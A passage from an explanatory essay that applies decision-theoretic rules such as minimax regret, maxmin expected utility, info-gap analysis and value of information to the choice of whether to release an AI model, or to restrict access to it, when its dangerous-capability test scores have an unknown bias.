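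Qiu and Stoye apply the rule to a Colombian programme that subsidised college for students who passed an ability cutoff and a test of family wealth. They ask whether to raise the ability cutoff. The data showed how the subsidy affected students right at the edge of eligibility, but a higher cutoff would also exclude students further from the edge. For the largest increase considered, the estimated net loss was about $6,400 per student affected. If this estimate could be wrong by up to $4,100, the rule leaves the cutoff unchanged. If it could be wrong by up to $8,200, the rule gives the increase a weight of 11%, and at $12,200 the weight is 24%. They admit that their choice of bounds is ad hoc, and an AI evaluator could have the same trouble justifying a value of *k*.

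*Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (Yata, 2023) extends the approach to several measurements at once. Again, a single cutoff is best when the range of possible true values is small relative to the noise, and partial approval is best otherwise.

Montiel Olea and colleagues analyse a case of this kind, in which a policy-maker has trial results from several other countries. The possible bias is larger for countries that differ more from the policy-maker's own. If even the most similar country's result has a possible bias of more than 1.25 times its noise, relying on that result alone can minimise the largest regret. By analogy, an AI evaluator might rely only on the test with the smallest possible bias. Minimax regret depends only on the worst case, in which the other tests don't narrow the range, although they could in other cases, as the clinicians' records did.

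### When the errors have different costs

Stoye's result assumes that a point of ability above the line matters as much as a point below it. To restore the 9 to 1 ratio, suppose that releasing a model costs 9 units for each point above 50, while withholding it still costs 1 unit for each point below. Suppose too that the noise has been averaged away. Manski gives a formula for this situation, which in the terms used here becomes:

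share released = largest forgone benefit / (largest forgone benefit + largest harm)

If the settled score is 44, the model's ability is between 32 and 56. Releasing it could cause a loss of up to 6 × 9 = 54 units, and withholding it could cause a loss of up to 18. The share released is 18/72, or a quarter. The largest possible regret is then 13.5 units, which is both a quarter of 54 (if the ability is 56) and three quarters of 18 (if it is 32). Releasing the model to everyone would risk a regret of 54, and withholding it from everyone would risk 18.

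When the errors cost the same per point, the formula becomes (62 − score)/24. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification*, derive this version for the case where the possible bias swamps the noise. The two cost ratios give very different shares:

| Settled score | Share released, equal costs per point | Share released, 9 to 1 per point |
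|---|---|---|
| 40 | 92% | 55% |
| 44 | 75% | 25% |
| 45 | 71% | 21% |
| 50 | 50% | 10% |
| 58 | 17% | 2% |

A decision-maker who must fully release or fully withhold the model should compare the largest possible loss from each option and choose the option with the smaller one. With costs per point at 9 to 1, the two losses are equal at a score of 40.4. With equally likely biases, the expected-cost rule happened to give the same cutoff for fixed costs, but it would put the cutoff at 44 for costs per point. Minimax regret is stricter because it depends on the most extreme harm and benefit, however unlikely they are.

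The shape of the costs matters even more for minimax regret than for expected cost. Under the original fixed costs of 9 and 1, the largest harm is 9 units and the largest forgone benefit is 1 unit at every score between 38 and 62. The share released would be 10% throughout that range, so a model scoring 39 would get the same treatment as one scoring 61. A decision-maker who had to choose between full release and none would set the cutoff at 38.

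Combining noise with unequal losses is harder, because the exact solutions rely on symmetry between the two sides. *Epsilon-Minimax Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems* (2025) presents an algorithm that approximates solutions and tests it on Stoye's symmetric case. Qiu and Stoye consider it successful there but say its practicality in harder cases has yet to be studied.

### Can access to an AI model be divided?

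Releasing "a quarter" of a model could mean giving access to a quarter of the people who want it, or holding a single lottery with a 25% chance that they all get access and a 75% chance that none do. Qiu and Stoye's theory covers both, and the expected regret is the same. But a lottery exposes society to either the whole risk or none of it, so it would be a strange way to hedge against a catastrophe.

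A decision-maker who dislikes lotteries could avoid an explicit one by letting the random final digits of a noisy score decide, for example by releasing a model that scores 45.2 and withholding one that scores 45.1. Montiel Olea and colleagues note that such rules can perform nearly as well as the best randomised rules, but call them "unattractive and unnatural". Developers and regulators would also find it hard to defend such a rule in public.

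Dividing access between people is more plausible, but only if the harm shrinks in proportion. The formulas assume that a quarter of the access brings a quarter of the benefit and a quarter of the harm. That could be roughly true of online fraud, where each additional criminal with access does some additional damage. It is much less likely to be true of a catastrophic attack that one person could carry out.

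Suppose ten people would use the model in the last example to cause the same catastrophe, and any one of them could do it alone. If each has a 25% chance of getting access, the chance that at least one of them succeeds in getting it is:

1 − 0.75¹⁰ = 94%

The expected harm in the dangerous case would be 51 units rather than 13.5. The best share to release would fall from 25% to about 4%, and the largest regret would be 17.3 units, only slightly less than the 18 units from withholding the model altogether. Partial access would therefore lose most of its value as a hedge.

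Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, rules out this kind of hedge. Anyone who downloads the weights can share copies, so limiting the initial release to a quarter of the public would not limit access for long. The developer also can't take the model back when new evidence arrives.

Partial approval is attractive largely because it can be adjusted later. In *Adaptive Minimax-Regret Treatment Choice with Application to Drug Approval*, Manski considers a planner who treats a new group of patients in each period. The planner can give a new drug to some of them, observe the results, and change the share for the next group. A developer that serves a model from its own computers could similarly widen or narrow access.

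Developers already stage access to their models, though they don't assign it at random. When Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, it offered Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Its access programme for defenders had started in April with about 50 partners and was adding about 150 more organisations. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that OpenAI likewise gave unrestricted access to its hacking-capable models only to vetted researchers and to government and corporate partners.

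Vetting can be better than a lottery because it favours users who are likely to do more good and less harm. For a given number of users, it should lower the largest harm and preserve more of the benefit. But the developer learns less about wider release. If 200 carefully chosen organisations use a model without incident, the developer still knows little about what a malicious novice would do with it. The developer would learn more by giving access to a random sample of the public, but that would be more dangerous.

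Unequal access also raises a question of fairness. *Diversified Treatment under Ambiguity* (Manski, 2025) discusses the possibility that a society prefers to treat people equally, even when treating them differently would be a good hedge. In medicine, the people who receive a new drug also bear most of its risks. With a hacking model, the organisations that have access may get the benefits while those without access bear the harm.

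### When the model is already in use

So far, the status quo has meant withholding the model. If a model is already in public use when a test raises doubts about it, the status quo is ordinarily to leave it available, but the worst-case rule doesn't support doing so. In the theorem of Montiel Olea and colleagues, the status quo is attractive because its worst outcome is no worse than the alternative's. For a deployed model, that may be truer of withdrawal than of continued use.

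Withdrawing the model can also have unknown consequences. Companies may rely on it to find flaws in their software, while attackers may have another model that is just as capable. If both options could turn out arbitrarily badly, the worst-case rule typically gives no guidance, because every decision rule then has an equally bad worst case.

Minimax regret doesn't require deciding which option is the status quo, because regret depends only on the difference between the two options in each possible case. Actual harm from switching still matters. In the example with a score of 44, suppose that withdrawing the model would disrupt its users, causing 18 units of harm whether or not the model is dangerous. The largest regret from withdrawing it rises from 18 to 36 units, and the largest regret from keeping it falls from 54 to 36. The share of access to keep rises from a quarter to a half.

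This gives developers an incentive to deploy a model before the tests are finished, because every user who depends on it strengthens the case for leaving it available. A regulator could remove the incentive by refusing to count disruption that the developer caused by deploying early. But users would still suffer that disruption, so ignoring it could lead to a worse decision about that model. Finishing the tests before deployment avoids this conflict because no users depend on the model yet.

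### Objections to minimax regret

Herman Chernoff, a statistician, argued in 1954 that minimax regret can respond to the list of options in an unreasonable way. Adding an option that the decision-maker doesn't choose can change the choice between the others. Consider the model with a score of 44 again, with no partial release and only the two extreme abilities possible. The developer now adds the option of publishing the weights, which would bring large benefits if the model is safe and do great harm if it is dangerous:

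| Option | Payoff if ability is 32 | Payoff if ability is 56 | Largest regret without the option to publish | Largest regret with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 18 | 60 |
| Release through the developer's own service | +18 | −54 | 54 | 54 |
| Publish the weights | +60 | −200 | not available | 200 |

If publishing the model is not an option, the developer should withhold it. Adding that option means the developer should instead release the model through its own service, even though publishing is by far the worst option on this standard, and neither the evidence nor the consequences of the two original options have changed.

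*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) shows that this problem is widespread. Any option that is best in at least one scenario can become the minimax-regret choice if someone adds a suitably designed alternative. A developer eager to release a model could therefore add an extreme option just to make withholding the model look worse.

Defenders reply that the dependence has limits. The axioms in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) include a weaker condition, under which adding options that are never strictly the best can't change which of the original options is preferred. *Maximin Safety* (2015) notes that this rules out decoys, options plainly inferior to another on the list. Publishing the weights would be the best choice if the model were safe, so it is not a decoy. If publishing were possible and worth 60 units, withholding a safe model would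 give up more than it first appeared.

Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, goes further and treats this dependence on the menu as a sign of how much ambiguity the decision-maker perceives. Manski doesn't think it is a good reason to reject the rule, since there will generally be a minimax-regret choice that no other option beats in every case. These replies make the behaviour easier to understand, but to prevent manipulation, a developer and its regulator would still have to agree on the list of realistic options before the test, just as they might agree on the cutoff.

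Other theorists conclude that decision-makers should abandon minimax regret. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) argues from a set of axioms for the Hurwicz criterion, which takes a weighted average of an option's best and worst outcomes. Releasing the model that scored 44 could gain 18 units or lose 54, so release is better than withholding only if the best outcome has a weight of more than 75%. The decision then depends on how optimistic someone chooses to be, which may be no easier to defend than a probability.

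Another objection is that the worst cases may be implausible. Opocher acknowledges that the situation that determines the largest regret is often artificial and would seldom arise in practice. In the running example, the answer depends entirely on the two ends of the bias interval. The evaluators calculated each end by assuming that one error was as large as possible and the other as small as possible, so these ends are also the values with the weakest support.

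The width of the interval therefore has a large effect on the decision. For a settled score of 44 and costs of 9 to 1 per point:

| Bias interval | Possible ability | Share released |
|---|---|---|
| −4 to +4 | 40 to 48 | 100% |
| −7 to +7 | 37 to 51 | 59% |
| −12 to +12 | 32 to 56 | 25% |
| −20 to +20 | 24 to 64 | 17% |

Evaluators who widen the interval just to be safe will make the decision stricter, much as the toxicologists' extra safety factors did, while leaving out an awkward possibility will make it more lenient. Manski argues that the range of possibilities must rest on credible theory and data, and that society should decide separately how to value the outcomes. He also acknowledges that decision theory covers only the possibilities people have thought to list. Minimax regret therefore offers no protection against a source of bias that evaluators have overlooked.

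Opocher suggests recalculating the worst case after seeing the data, using only the possibilities that remain. In the running example, a settled score of 44 already excludes any ability below 32 or above 56, but it can't show whether an ability of 56 is less plausible than one of 45. To take such differences into account, the decision-maker has to bring back some probabilities, though a range of them may be enough.

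## Checking a decision against many possible biases

Evaluators who can't defend a single probability for the bias may still be able to defend a minimum or a range. That is often enough to choose between releasing a model and treating it as dangerous (called "safeguards" in this section).

### The break-even probability

Suppose for simplicity that the test's bias is either −12 or +12, so the model with a settled score of 45 has an ability of either 57 or 33. Let *q* be the chance that the test understates the model's ability, in which case the model is dangerous. The expected loss is 9*q* for release and 1 − *q* for safeguards, and the two are equal when *q* is 10%. Choosing between them therefore only requires judging whether *q* is above or below 10%.

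Suppose three experts put the chance that the test understates the system's abilities at 15%, 50% and 90%. They disagree about which way the test probably errs, but all three should choose safeguards, because only someone who puts the chance below 10% should prefer release. The experts can therefore spend their time on whether any evidence supports a figure that low.

The break-even probability depends on how bad each error is. If a missed danger is only 3 times as bad as a false alarm, the break-even probability rises to 25%, and the first expert should switch to release. If a missed danger is 99 times as bad, it falls to 1%. If the loss instead grows with distance from the danger line, at 9 units per point for a missed danger and 1 unit per point for a false alarm, release could lead to a loss of 63 units and safeguards to a loss of 17, so the break-even probability is 17/80, or about 21%.

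If the bias can take only two values and costs are fixed, the break-even probability is 10% for every score between 38 and 62, as if a score of 40 were just as worrying as a score of 60. When the bias can take any value in the interval, the experts have to consider its size as well as its direction. For a model that scores 45, they should ask whether there is more than a 10% chance that the test understates by over 5 points. For a model that scores 40, they should ask the same about an understatement of over 10 points. The three experts might agree about the first model and disagree about the second, and if their estimates fall on both sides of the break-even figure, this method can't settle the decision.

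### Choosing with a range of probabilities

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, proposed a rule for people who have a set of probabilities instead of one. They calculate the expected result of each option under every probability in the set, then choose the option whose worst expected result is best. If the evaluators accept any value of *q* from 20% to 80%, the expected costs are:

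| Chance that the test understates | Expected cost of release | Expected cost of safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 80% | 7.2 | 0.2 |

The worst expected loss is 7.2 for release and 0.8 for safeguards, so the rule selects safeguards. This rule is less extreme than the pure worst-case rule because it leaves out probabilities that the evidence has excluded. If the range of probabilities were 1% to 5%, the worst expected losses would be 0.45 for release and 0.99 for safeguards, and the model could be released even though it might be dangerous.

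With a range of 20% to 80%, safeguards have a lower expected loss than release at every probability, so a decision-maker hardly needs a special rule. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls a choice "objectively rational" if it does at least as well as the alternative under every probability in the set, and "subjectively rational" if its worst expected result is at least as good as the alternative's. If the range started at 5% instead, release would have the lower expected loss at that end, 0.45 against 0.95. Safeguards would still have the better worst case, 0.95 against 7.2, so they would be subjectively but not objectively rational. A developer that wanted to release the model could then accept the evaluators' range and argue that the true figure is near the bottom of it, whereas with the original range it would have to dispute the range itself.

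A mixture of options can also do better than either option alone. If harm and benefit both shrink in proportion to access, giving a tenth of users access costs 0.9 units whatever *q* is:

0.1 × 9*q* + 0.9 × (1 − *q*) = 0.9

This slightly beats full safeguards when the range is 5% to 80%, but not when it is 20% to 80%, because the loss from full safeguards is then at most 0.8. Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms allow such hedging. Mixing each of two options with the same certain outcome must not change which one someone prefers, but mixing each with the same uncertain outcome may, because the uncertainties can offset each other.

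The rule's weakness is that its answer depends only on the two ends of the range the evaluators choose. If they widen the range to 0% to 100%, it becomes the pure worst-case rule. It can also favour an option that is worse across most of the range. With a range of 5% to 12%, release has the lower expected loss at every value below 10%, but the rule favours safeguards because their highest expected loss is 0.95, against 1.08 for release.

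### Weighting the best and worst cases

The economist Leonid Hurwicz's criterion lets a decision-maker be partly optimistic. Cui (2021), in *Individualized Decision-Making Under Partial Identification*, writes it as:

value of an option = *α* × best result + (1 − *α*) × worst result

An *α* of 1 is complete optimism, and an *α* of 0 gives the worst-case rule. Cui shows that if the decision-maker can't randomise, an *α* of one half gives the same answers as minimax regret in the problems the paper covers.

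Cui applies several decision rules to data on American men who were teenagers or in their early twenties in 1966, asking which of them would have earned more with education beyond high school. The data give only a range for each man's prospects. For one man, complete optimism favours going to college, while the worst-case rule and minimax regret both favour not going, because the rules treat the same range differently.

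More awkwardly, the criterion's result for the model that scored 45 depends on how outcomes are measured. If withholding the model counts as 0, releasing it counts as +1 when the model is safe and −9 when it is dangerous, so release is better only when *α* is above 90%. The rest of the running example instead counts a correct decision as costing nothing. Release then costs 0 or 9 and safeguards cost 0 or 1, so safeguards are better at any *α* below 100%.

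Both sets of numbers describe the same consequences, and the expected-cost rule gives the same answer with either. Hurwicz's criterion gives different answers because it takes the worst case for each option separately. The worst case for safeguards is that the model is safe, the worst case for release is that it is dangerous, and the model can't be both. A developer and a regulator would therefore have to agree on how to measure costs as well as on *α*.

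### When the probability estimates disagree

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, keep all the probability estimates instead of only the extreme ones. The decision-maker gives each estimate a weight, works out the expected result of an option under each, and passes those results through a curve, φ, before averaging them:

value of an option = weighted average of φ(expected result under each estimate)

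If φ is a straight line, this is the ordinary expected-cost rule. If φ curves so that bad expected results count for more, the decision-maker is averse to ambiguity, meaning uncertainty about the probabilities themselves.

Suppose one group of evaluators puts the chance that the test understates at 2% and another puts it at 16%, and the decision-maker trusts both groups equally. The average is 9%, just below the break-even figure, so the expected-cost rule favours release. A simple way to penalise bad expected results is to square the costs before averaging:

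| | Release | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost if the chance is 2% | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| Expected cost if the chance is 16% | 1.44 | 0.84 |
| Average | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Average of the squares | 1.05 | 0.83 |

Safeguards are now the better choice, because their loss hardly depends on which group is right. Raising the losses to higher powers gives the largest ones more weight, until the rule effectively compares only each option's largest loss, 1.44 against 0.98, as Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule does.

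The model usefully separates what someone believes from how they feel about not knowing. Two regulators could agree on the weights for the two groups and disagree only about φ. But the method requires more judgements than ordinary expected cost does. Evaluators who couldn't give a probability for the bias must now say how likely several possible values of that probability are, and someone must also choose φ. In this example, raising costs to the power of 1.3 favours release, but raising them to the power of 1.5 favours safeguards.

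*Model and Predictive Uncertainty* (Denti and Pomatto, 2022) provides a later foundation for the model and studies a special case in which the decision-maker believes that data could reveal the true probabilities. More runs of the same capability test wouldn't reveal them. Evaluators would need a record of how far similar tests had been wrong about earlier AI systems, and they can't be sure that this year's test resembles those tests.

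### How wrong the estimate can be

Info-gap analysis doesn't use probabilities. It needs a best estimate, a list of options and the worst outcome the decision-maker would accept. For each option, the analyst allows for larger and larger errors in the estimate until the option could lead to an unacceptable outcome. The option's robustness is the largest error it can withstand.

If the best estimate of the bias is zero and a missed danger is unacceptable, releasing a model with a settled score of 40 is right unless the test understates its capability by more than 10 points, so the decision's robustness is 10. For the model that scored 45, the robustness is 5. A lower standard makes the decision to release more robust. If each point above the danger line causes a loss of 9 units and society will tolerate a loss of 18, releasing the model that scored 40 is acceptable unless the test understates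 its capability by more than 12 points.

Ben-Haim, an engineering professor at the Technion and the method's main advocate, pairs robustness with "opportuneness", which measures how wrong the estimate must be before an unexpectedly good outcome becomes possible (Ben-Haim, 2010). If the danger threshold is 50, a model that scored 58 looks dangerous, but it would be safe to release if the test overstated its ability by more than 8 points.

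The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has criticised info-gap analysis for years. In *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory*, he argues that its measure of robustness is a simple case of the worst-case rule and is "local", because it works outward from an estimate. *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making*, on his website, adds that the method therefore does not account for the size of the whole region of uncertainty.

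In the running example, suppose the evaluators' best estimate of the bias for the model that scored 40 is −12 instead of zero. The model's estimated ability is then 52, so release is wrong even if the estimate is correct, and it has no robustness. Safeguards stay right until the estimate is off by 2 points. If the aim is simply to classify the model correctly, info-gap analysis now favours safeguards, although they are wrong for every bias from −10 to +12, which is 22 points of the 24-point interval. With the same score and bias interval but an estimate of zero, it favours release.

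Ben-Haim replies that the analysis isn't local, because the range of errors it considers keeps growing, usually without limit. He adds that it doesn't assume the estimate is correct, since its purpose is to find out how wrong the estimate can be. He accepts that a different estimate will usually change the decision.

He also denies that info-gap analysis is the worst-case rule under another name. The worst-case rule requires a limit on how large the error could be, and info-gap analysis doesn't. Even when the limit is known, the two methods can favour different options. Suppose light safeguards lead to a loss of 1 unit plus 0.5 for each point by which the test understates capability, while heavy safeguards lead to a loss of 4 units plus 0.2 for each point. If the test could understate by as much as 12 points, the loss could reach 7 units with light safeguards and 6.4 with heavy ones, so the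 worst-case rule favours heavy safeguards. But if the largest loss society can accept is 4.5 units, info-gap analysis favours light safeguards, because they stay within that limit up to an understatement of 7 points, and heavy ones only up to 2.5.

Ben-Haim concedes that one can always describe an info-gap choice as a worst-case choice by picking a suitable limit on the error, so part of the dispute is about terminology. His reply does not resolve the objection about the starting point. The search has no set limit, but for each option it stops at the first failure, and where that failure comes depends on where the search began. When the direction of the bias is unknown, zero may be no better supported as a starting point than −6 or +6.

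Ben-Haim cites theorems that state when the most robust option is also the most likely to succeed. Evaluators would have to show that their problem meets those conditions. If they can't, the result is still useful as a plain statement about the decision. For example, "Release is wrong if the test understates by more than 10 points" is true whatever the estimate, and it gives experts something definite to argue about.

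### Looking for the cases where a policy fails

Analysts at RAND, an American research organisation, developed robust decision making for problems where predictions are unreliable. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that relying on predictions for such problems can undermine trust and hinder good decisions. Analysts who use robust decision making instead start with a proposed policy and look for the circumstances in which it would fail.

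The people involved first agree on their goals, the available policies and the main uncertainties. Analysts connect these in a model, usually a computer model, and use it to test each policy in hundreds or thousands of scenarios. They then look for what the failures have in common, revise the policies and test them again.

In the running example, the test's overstatement and understatement can each be 0, 3, 6, 9 or 12 points, which gives 25 combinations, few enough to check by hand. For a settled score of 45, the model is dangerous only if the understatement exceeds the overstatement by more than 5 points. Releasing the model therefore fails in 6 of the 25 combinations, all of which have an understatement of at least 6 points and an overstatement of at most 6.

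The failures suggest a revision. Suppose that weak elicitation in these scenarios always means too small a token budget, so that a model whose ability the test understates was still improving when it reached the cap. A policy of applying safeguards only to such models gives:

| Policy | Missed dangers | False alarms | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always release | 6 | 0 | 19 |
| Always apply safeguards | 0 | 19 | 6 |
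| Apply safeguards only if the score was still rising | 0 | 14 | 11 |

The revised policy has so far missed no dangerous models, and it causes fewer false alarms than requiring safeguards for every model. The next step is to look for a case where it fails. A model's score might have stopped rising because the testers left out a tool that attackers would use. If that tool would add 9 points and the test doesn't overstate the model's ability, the revised policy allows the release of a dangerous model. The evaluators could then also require tests with the tools that attackers are likely to have, and look for another case where the policy fails.

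The counts in the table are not probabilities, because analysts chose the 25 scenarios. Adding more scenarios with large overstatements would make missed dangers look rarer without any new evidence. People also have to decide what counts as robust. A decision-maker who wanted to be right in as many scenarios as possible would always release the model, while one who wanted to avoid the worst losses would choose the revised policy or full safeguards. The method shows what each choice involves, but people still have to weigh the possible losses. It also can't find a failure that the analysts' model has no way to represent.

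### Applications to AI

So far, these methods have rarely been used in decisions about advanced AI. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a project proposal on the forum LessWrong, recommends building a model that could test policies against tens of thousands of scenarios. Its author knew of nobody doing this for AI governance. The proposal also warns that if the model succeeded, several think tanks using versions of it could all overlook the same failure.

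A similar but less formal method needs no computer. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, from the AI Futures Project, which also produced the forecast *AI 2027*, recommends trying to write a plausible scenario in which a proposed policy makes the world better. The group thinks many proposals for managing very advanced AI fail this test. A detailed scenario can reveal a practical obstacle that nobody thought to include in a model, though it covers only one of many possible futures.

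The closest worked example concerns self-driving cars, where regulators also have to choose a threshold without knowing what will follow. Kalra and Groves, two RAND researchers, asked whether the cars should go on sale once they are slightly safer than human drivers or only when they are nearly perfect. They describe their model in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (2017). Users supply assumptions, such as how fast the technology will improve and spread, and the model estimates how many people would die on the roads each year with and without the cars.

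In RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), Kalra and Groves examined 500 scenarios. Introducing the cars early saved more lives in the short term in most scenarios and in the long term in all of them. In one scenario, cars that are 10% safer than the average driver go on sale in 2020, improve to about 90% safer by 2035, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another, regulators insist on nearly perfect cars, which arrive in 2040 and save 580,000 lives by 2070.

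That result strongly supports a lenient threshold for the cars, because it holds whichever of the 500 scenarios is right. But every scenario assumes that the cars start out safer than human drivers and learn from driving, so early use makes later cars safer. The result doesn't support lenient thresholds in dangerous-capability tests, because releasing an AI model that can help someone build a weapon has no such built-in benefit, and a single failure could do far more harm than a car crash.

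Even for cars, Kalra stopped short of recommending the most lenient threshold. A serious crash might provoke a backlash that halted the industry, which could lead to more deaths than waiting would. No main input to the model directly represents a backlash, but a user could imitate one by assuming that people adopt the cars slowly. Kalra thought the right threshold was probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. Kalra's husband co-founded Nuro, a robotics and machine learning company, and was its president. RAND states that neither he nor his employers influenced the research.

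Kalra and Groves also noted that regulators had no accepted way to tell, before a particular car was in wide use, whether it had reached a safety threshold. Their 500 scenarios did not resolve this problem.

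## When to pay for better evidence instead of moving the cutoff

The rules so far treat the bias interval as fixed, but a decision-maker can also pay to narrow it. How much to pay depends on how much the new evidence would lower the expected cost of the decision. Economists call this reduction the value of information.

### What it is worth to know the direction

Take the model with a settled score of 45 again, with a bias of either −12 or +12 and a chance *q* that the test understates. Release has an expected cost of 9*q* and safeguards have one of 1 − *q*, and without more evidence the decision-maker bears the smaller of the two. If a study revealed the direction of the bias, the decision-maker would always choose correctly and bear no cost, so the study is worth exactly the cost it removes:

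value of knowing the direction = the smaller of 9*q* and 1 − *q*

The unit is the cost of one false alarm.

| Chance that the test understates | Better choice without a study | Value of knowing the direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | release | 0.09 |
| 5% | release | 0.45 |
| 10% | either | 0.9 |
| 50% | safeguards | 0.5 |
| 90% | safeguards | 0.1 |

The direction is most uncertain at 50%, but safeguards are clearly the better choice there, with an expected loss of 0.5 compared with 4.5 for release. The study can only help by sparing the decision-maker a false alarm, which would otherwise happen half the time. At 10%, both options have an expected loss of 0.9, so the decision-maker gains the most from finding out which one is right.

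Health economists find the same pattern. *Testing and Treating Women after Unsuccessful Conservative Treatments for Overactive Bladder* calculates the value of perfect information for a range of prices a health service might pay for an extra year of healthy life. In one analysis, the value spikes at about £12,700, where the preferred testing strategy changes. *Cost-Effectiveness of App-Guided Self-Management for Posttraumatic Stress* treats the value of perfect information as an upper limit on what further research should cost, above which it is better to decide on the current evidence.

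If the bias is equally likely to be anywhere from −12 to +12, learning it exactly is worth 0.5 for a model that scores 50, 0.71 for one that scores 45, and 0.9 for one that scores 40.4, the cutoff. It is worth nothing for models that score below 38 or above 62. Evaluators who can study only one of several models should therefore choose the one that scores closest to the cutoff, which may be some way from the danger line.

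### Evidence that is fallible or late

Real studies are sometimes wrong, so suppose one identifies the direction of the bias correctly 80% of the time, whichever direction it is. If *q* starts at 50%, this study is worth nothing, because even a reassuring result would leave a 20% chance that the model is dangerous, and the decision-maker should choose safeguards at anything above 10%. If *q* starts at 10%, a reassuring result lowers it to about 3% and an alarming one raises it to about 31%, so the result determines the decision. The expected cost falls from 0.9 to 0.36, which makes the study worth 0.54.

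Studies also take time. Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues (2022), in *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty*, count the cost of delay when they value tests of toxic chemicals. In their illustrative cases, speed matters so much that a quick test can be worth more than a slow one that removes more of the uncertainty. The running example can show the same thing. Suppose the decision covers one year, costs build up evenly over that year, and the decision-maker uses the better option while waiting:

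| Chance that the test understates | Value of a perfect study that takes six months | Value of an 80% accurate study that takes one month |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 |

The quick study is slightly better when the decision is balanced and useless when it isn't.

Hagiwara and colleagues also compare two kinds of regulator. One weighs costs against benefits and can always reach a decision, while the other waits until the middle 90% of the possible risks is entirely on one side of a target. Given a score of 45 and a bias interval from −12 to +12, the second regulator would keep asking for more test runs and never decide, because more runs don't reduce bias.

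These calculations need a value for *q*. Epanomeritakis and Viviano (2025), in *Learning What to Learn*, offer a way to choose between experiments without one. They consider researchers who already have cheap evidence with an unknown bias and can afford only some of the experiments that would correct it. Each plan gets a regret score:

regret = the larger of (variance / smallest achievable variance) and (worst squared bias / smallest achievable worst squared bias)

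The best plan has the lowest regret. Suppose thousands of extra runs of a capability test would give the smallest achievable variance but four times the smallest achievable squared bias, so the regret is 4. A small laboratory trial might have twice the smallest variance and 1.5 times the smallest squared bias, for a regret of 2. The trial is the better purchase, even though nobody has specified how large the bias is. However, the method is designed to produce an accurate estimate and doesn't account for which error does more harm.

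### What evaluators can buy

| Purchase | Effect on the bias interval |
|---|---|
| Better elicitation | Raises the lower end |
| Harder, more realistic tests | Lower the upper end |
| Trials with people | Can move both ends |
| Checks by outside evaluators | Mainly raise the lower end, if the evaluators have full access |
| Monitoring after release | Lowers the upper end if it catches serious misuse, but raises the lower end only slowly |

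Better elicitation reduces how much a test might understate a model's ability. If evaluators in the running example matched an attacker's token budget and tools and the model still scored 45, the developer could release it. If its score rose to 57, its ability would be between 45 and 57, and it would need safeguards. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* says added tools are especially important in hacking tests, and further training in tests of chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. It particularly emphasizes better elicitation for models whose weights the developer plans to publish.

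Harder tests reduce how much a result may overstate a model's ability, provided they are hard in the same ways as real work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in which models interpret raw laboratory data, because the charts in published papers tend to be clearer than what scientists see day to day. Evaluators can also use material that no model has memorised. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes a test in which OpenAI's model predicts the outcomes of 21 experiments that have not yet been made public.

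If a harder test removed all the overstatement in the running example, the interval would run from −12 to 0 and the cutoff would fall to 39.2. A model whose score dropped from 45 to 33 would be safe to release, since its ability could be at most 45. But harder tasks often take longer, so a low token cap could push the lower end of the interval down again.

A trial with people measures the model and its users together, so it can show whether a capability test overstates or understates what the model can do. Its value depends on how closely it resembles real use and whether it has enough participants. Active Site's trial was too small to establish how much AI helps novices.

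Outside evaluators can counter a developer's temptation to choose a reassuring interval. According to AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), the institute shares its findings on chemical and biological risks with AI companies, British officials and allied governments to inform deployment decisions. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* calls for giving testers versions of a model that don't refuse dangerous requests, which removes one reason tests understate what a model can do.

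Monitoring after release provides the most realistic evidence, but it is better at revealing a dangerous ability than at ruling one out. If someone uses the model to do serious damage, evaluators know that its ability is at least that high, whereas an absence of damage may only mean that nobody capable has tried. Monitoring can also measure how readily a model answers rather than what it can do. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes repeated tests of how models respond to 542 biology prompts. In early November 2026, the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. Because this was a change in how readily the model answered, it is weak evidence of what the model could do.

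### The case for regular trials

The Active Site trial of novices in a laboratory cost $1.9 million. In the post for METR, Righetti compares this with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, two leading biology benchmarks. Evaluators can reuse benchmarks on each new model, but models now outscore experts on most benchmarks within months, after which those benchmarks can no longer rule out danger.

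At *q* = 50%, a trial that settled the direction of the bias would be worth $1.9 million if a false alarm cost society more than $3.8 million. At *q* = 10%, a false alarm would need to cost only $2.1 million. Holding back a leading model for months probably costs much more than either figure. A trial that does not settle the direction, like Active Site's, is worth less, but money is still unlikely to be the main obstacle.

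Staff and time are harder to find. Righetti reports that a team of four worked on the trial for more than a year. Companies typically have days or weeks between finishing a model and its planned release, and four new leading models came out while the trial was running. Righetti therefore proposes a separate programme of trials, perhaps two a year, to check the cheap tests that companies run on every model between trials. Each trial could cover several models, since most of the cost is fixed.

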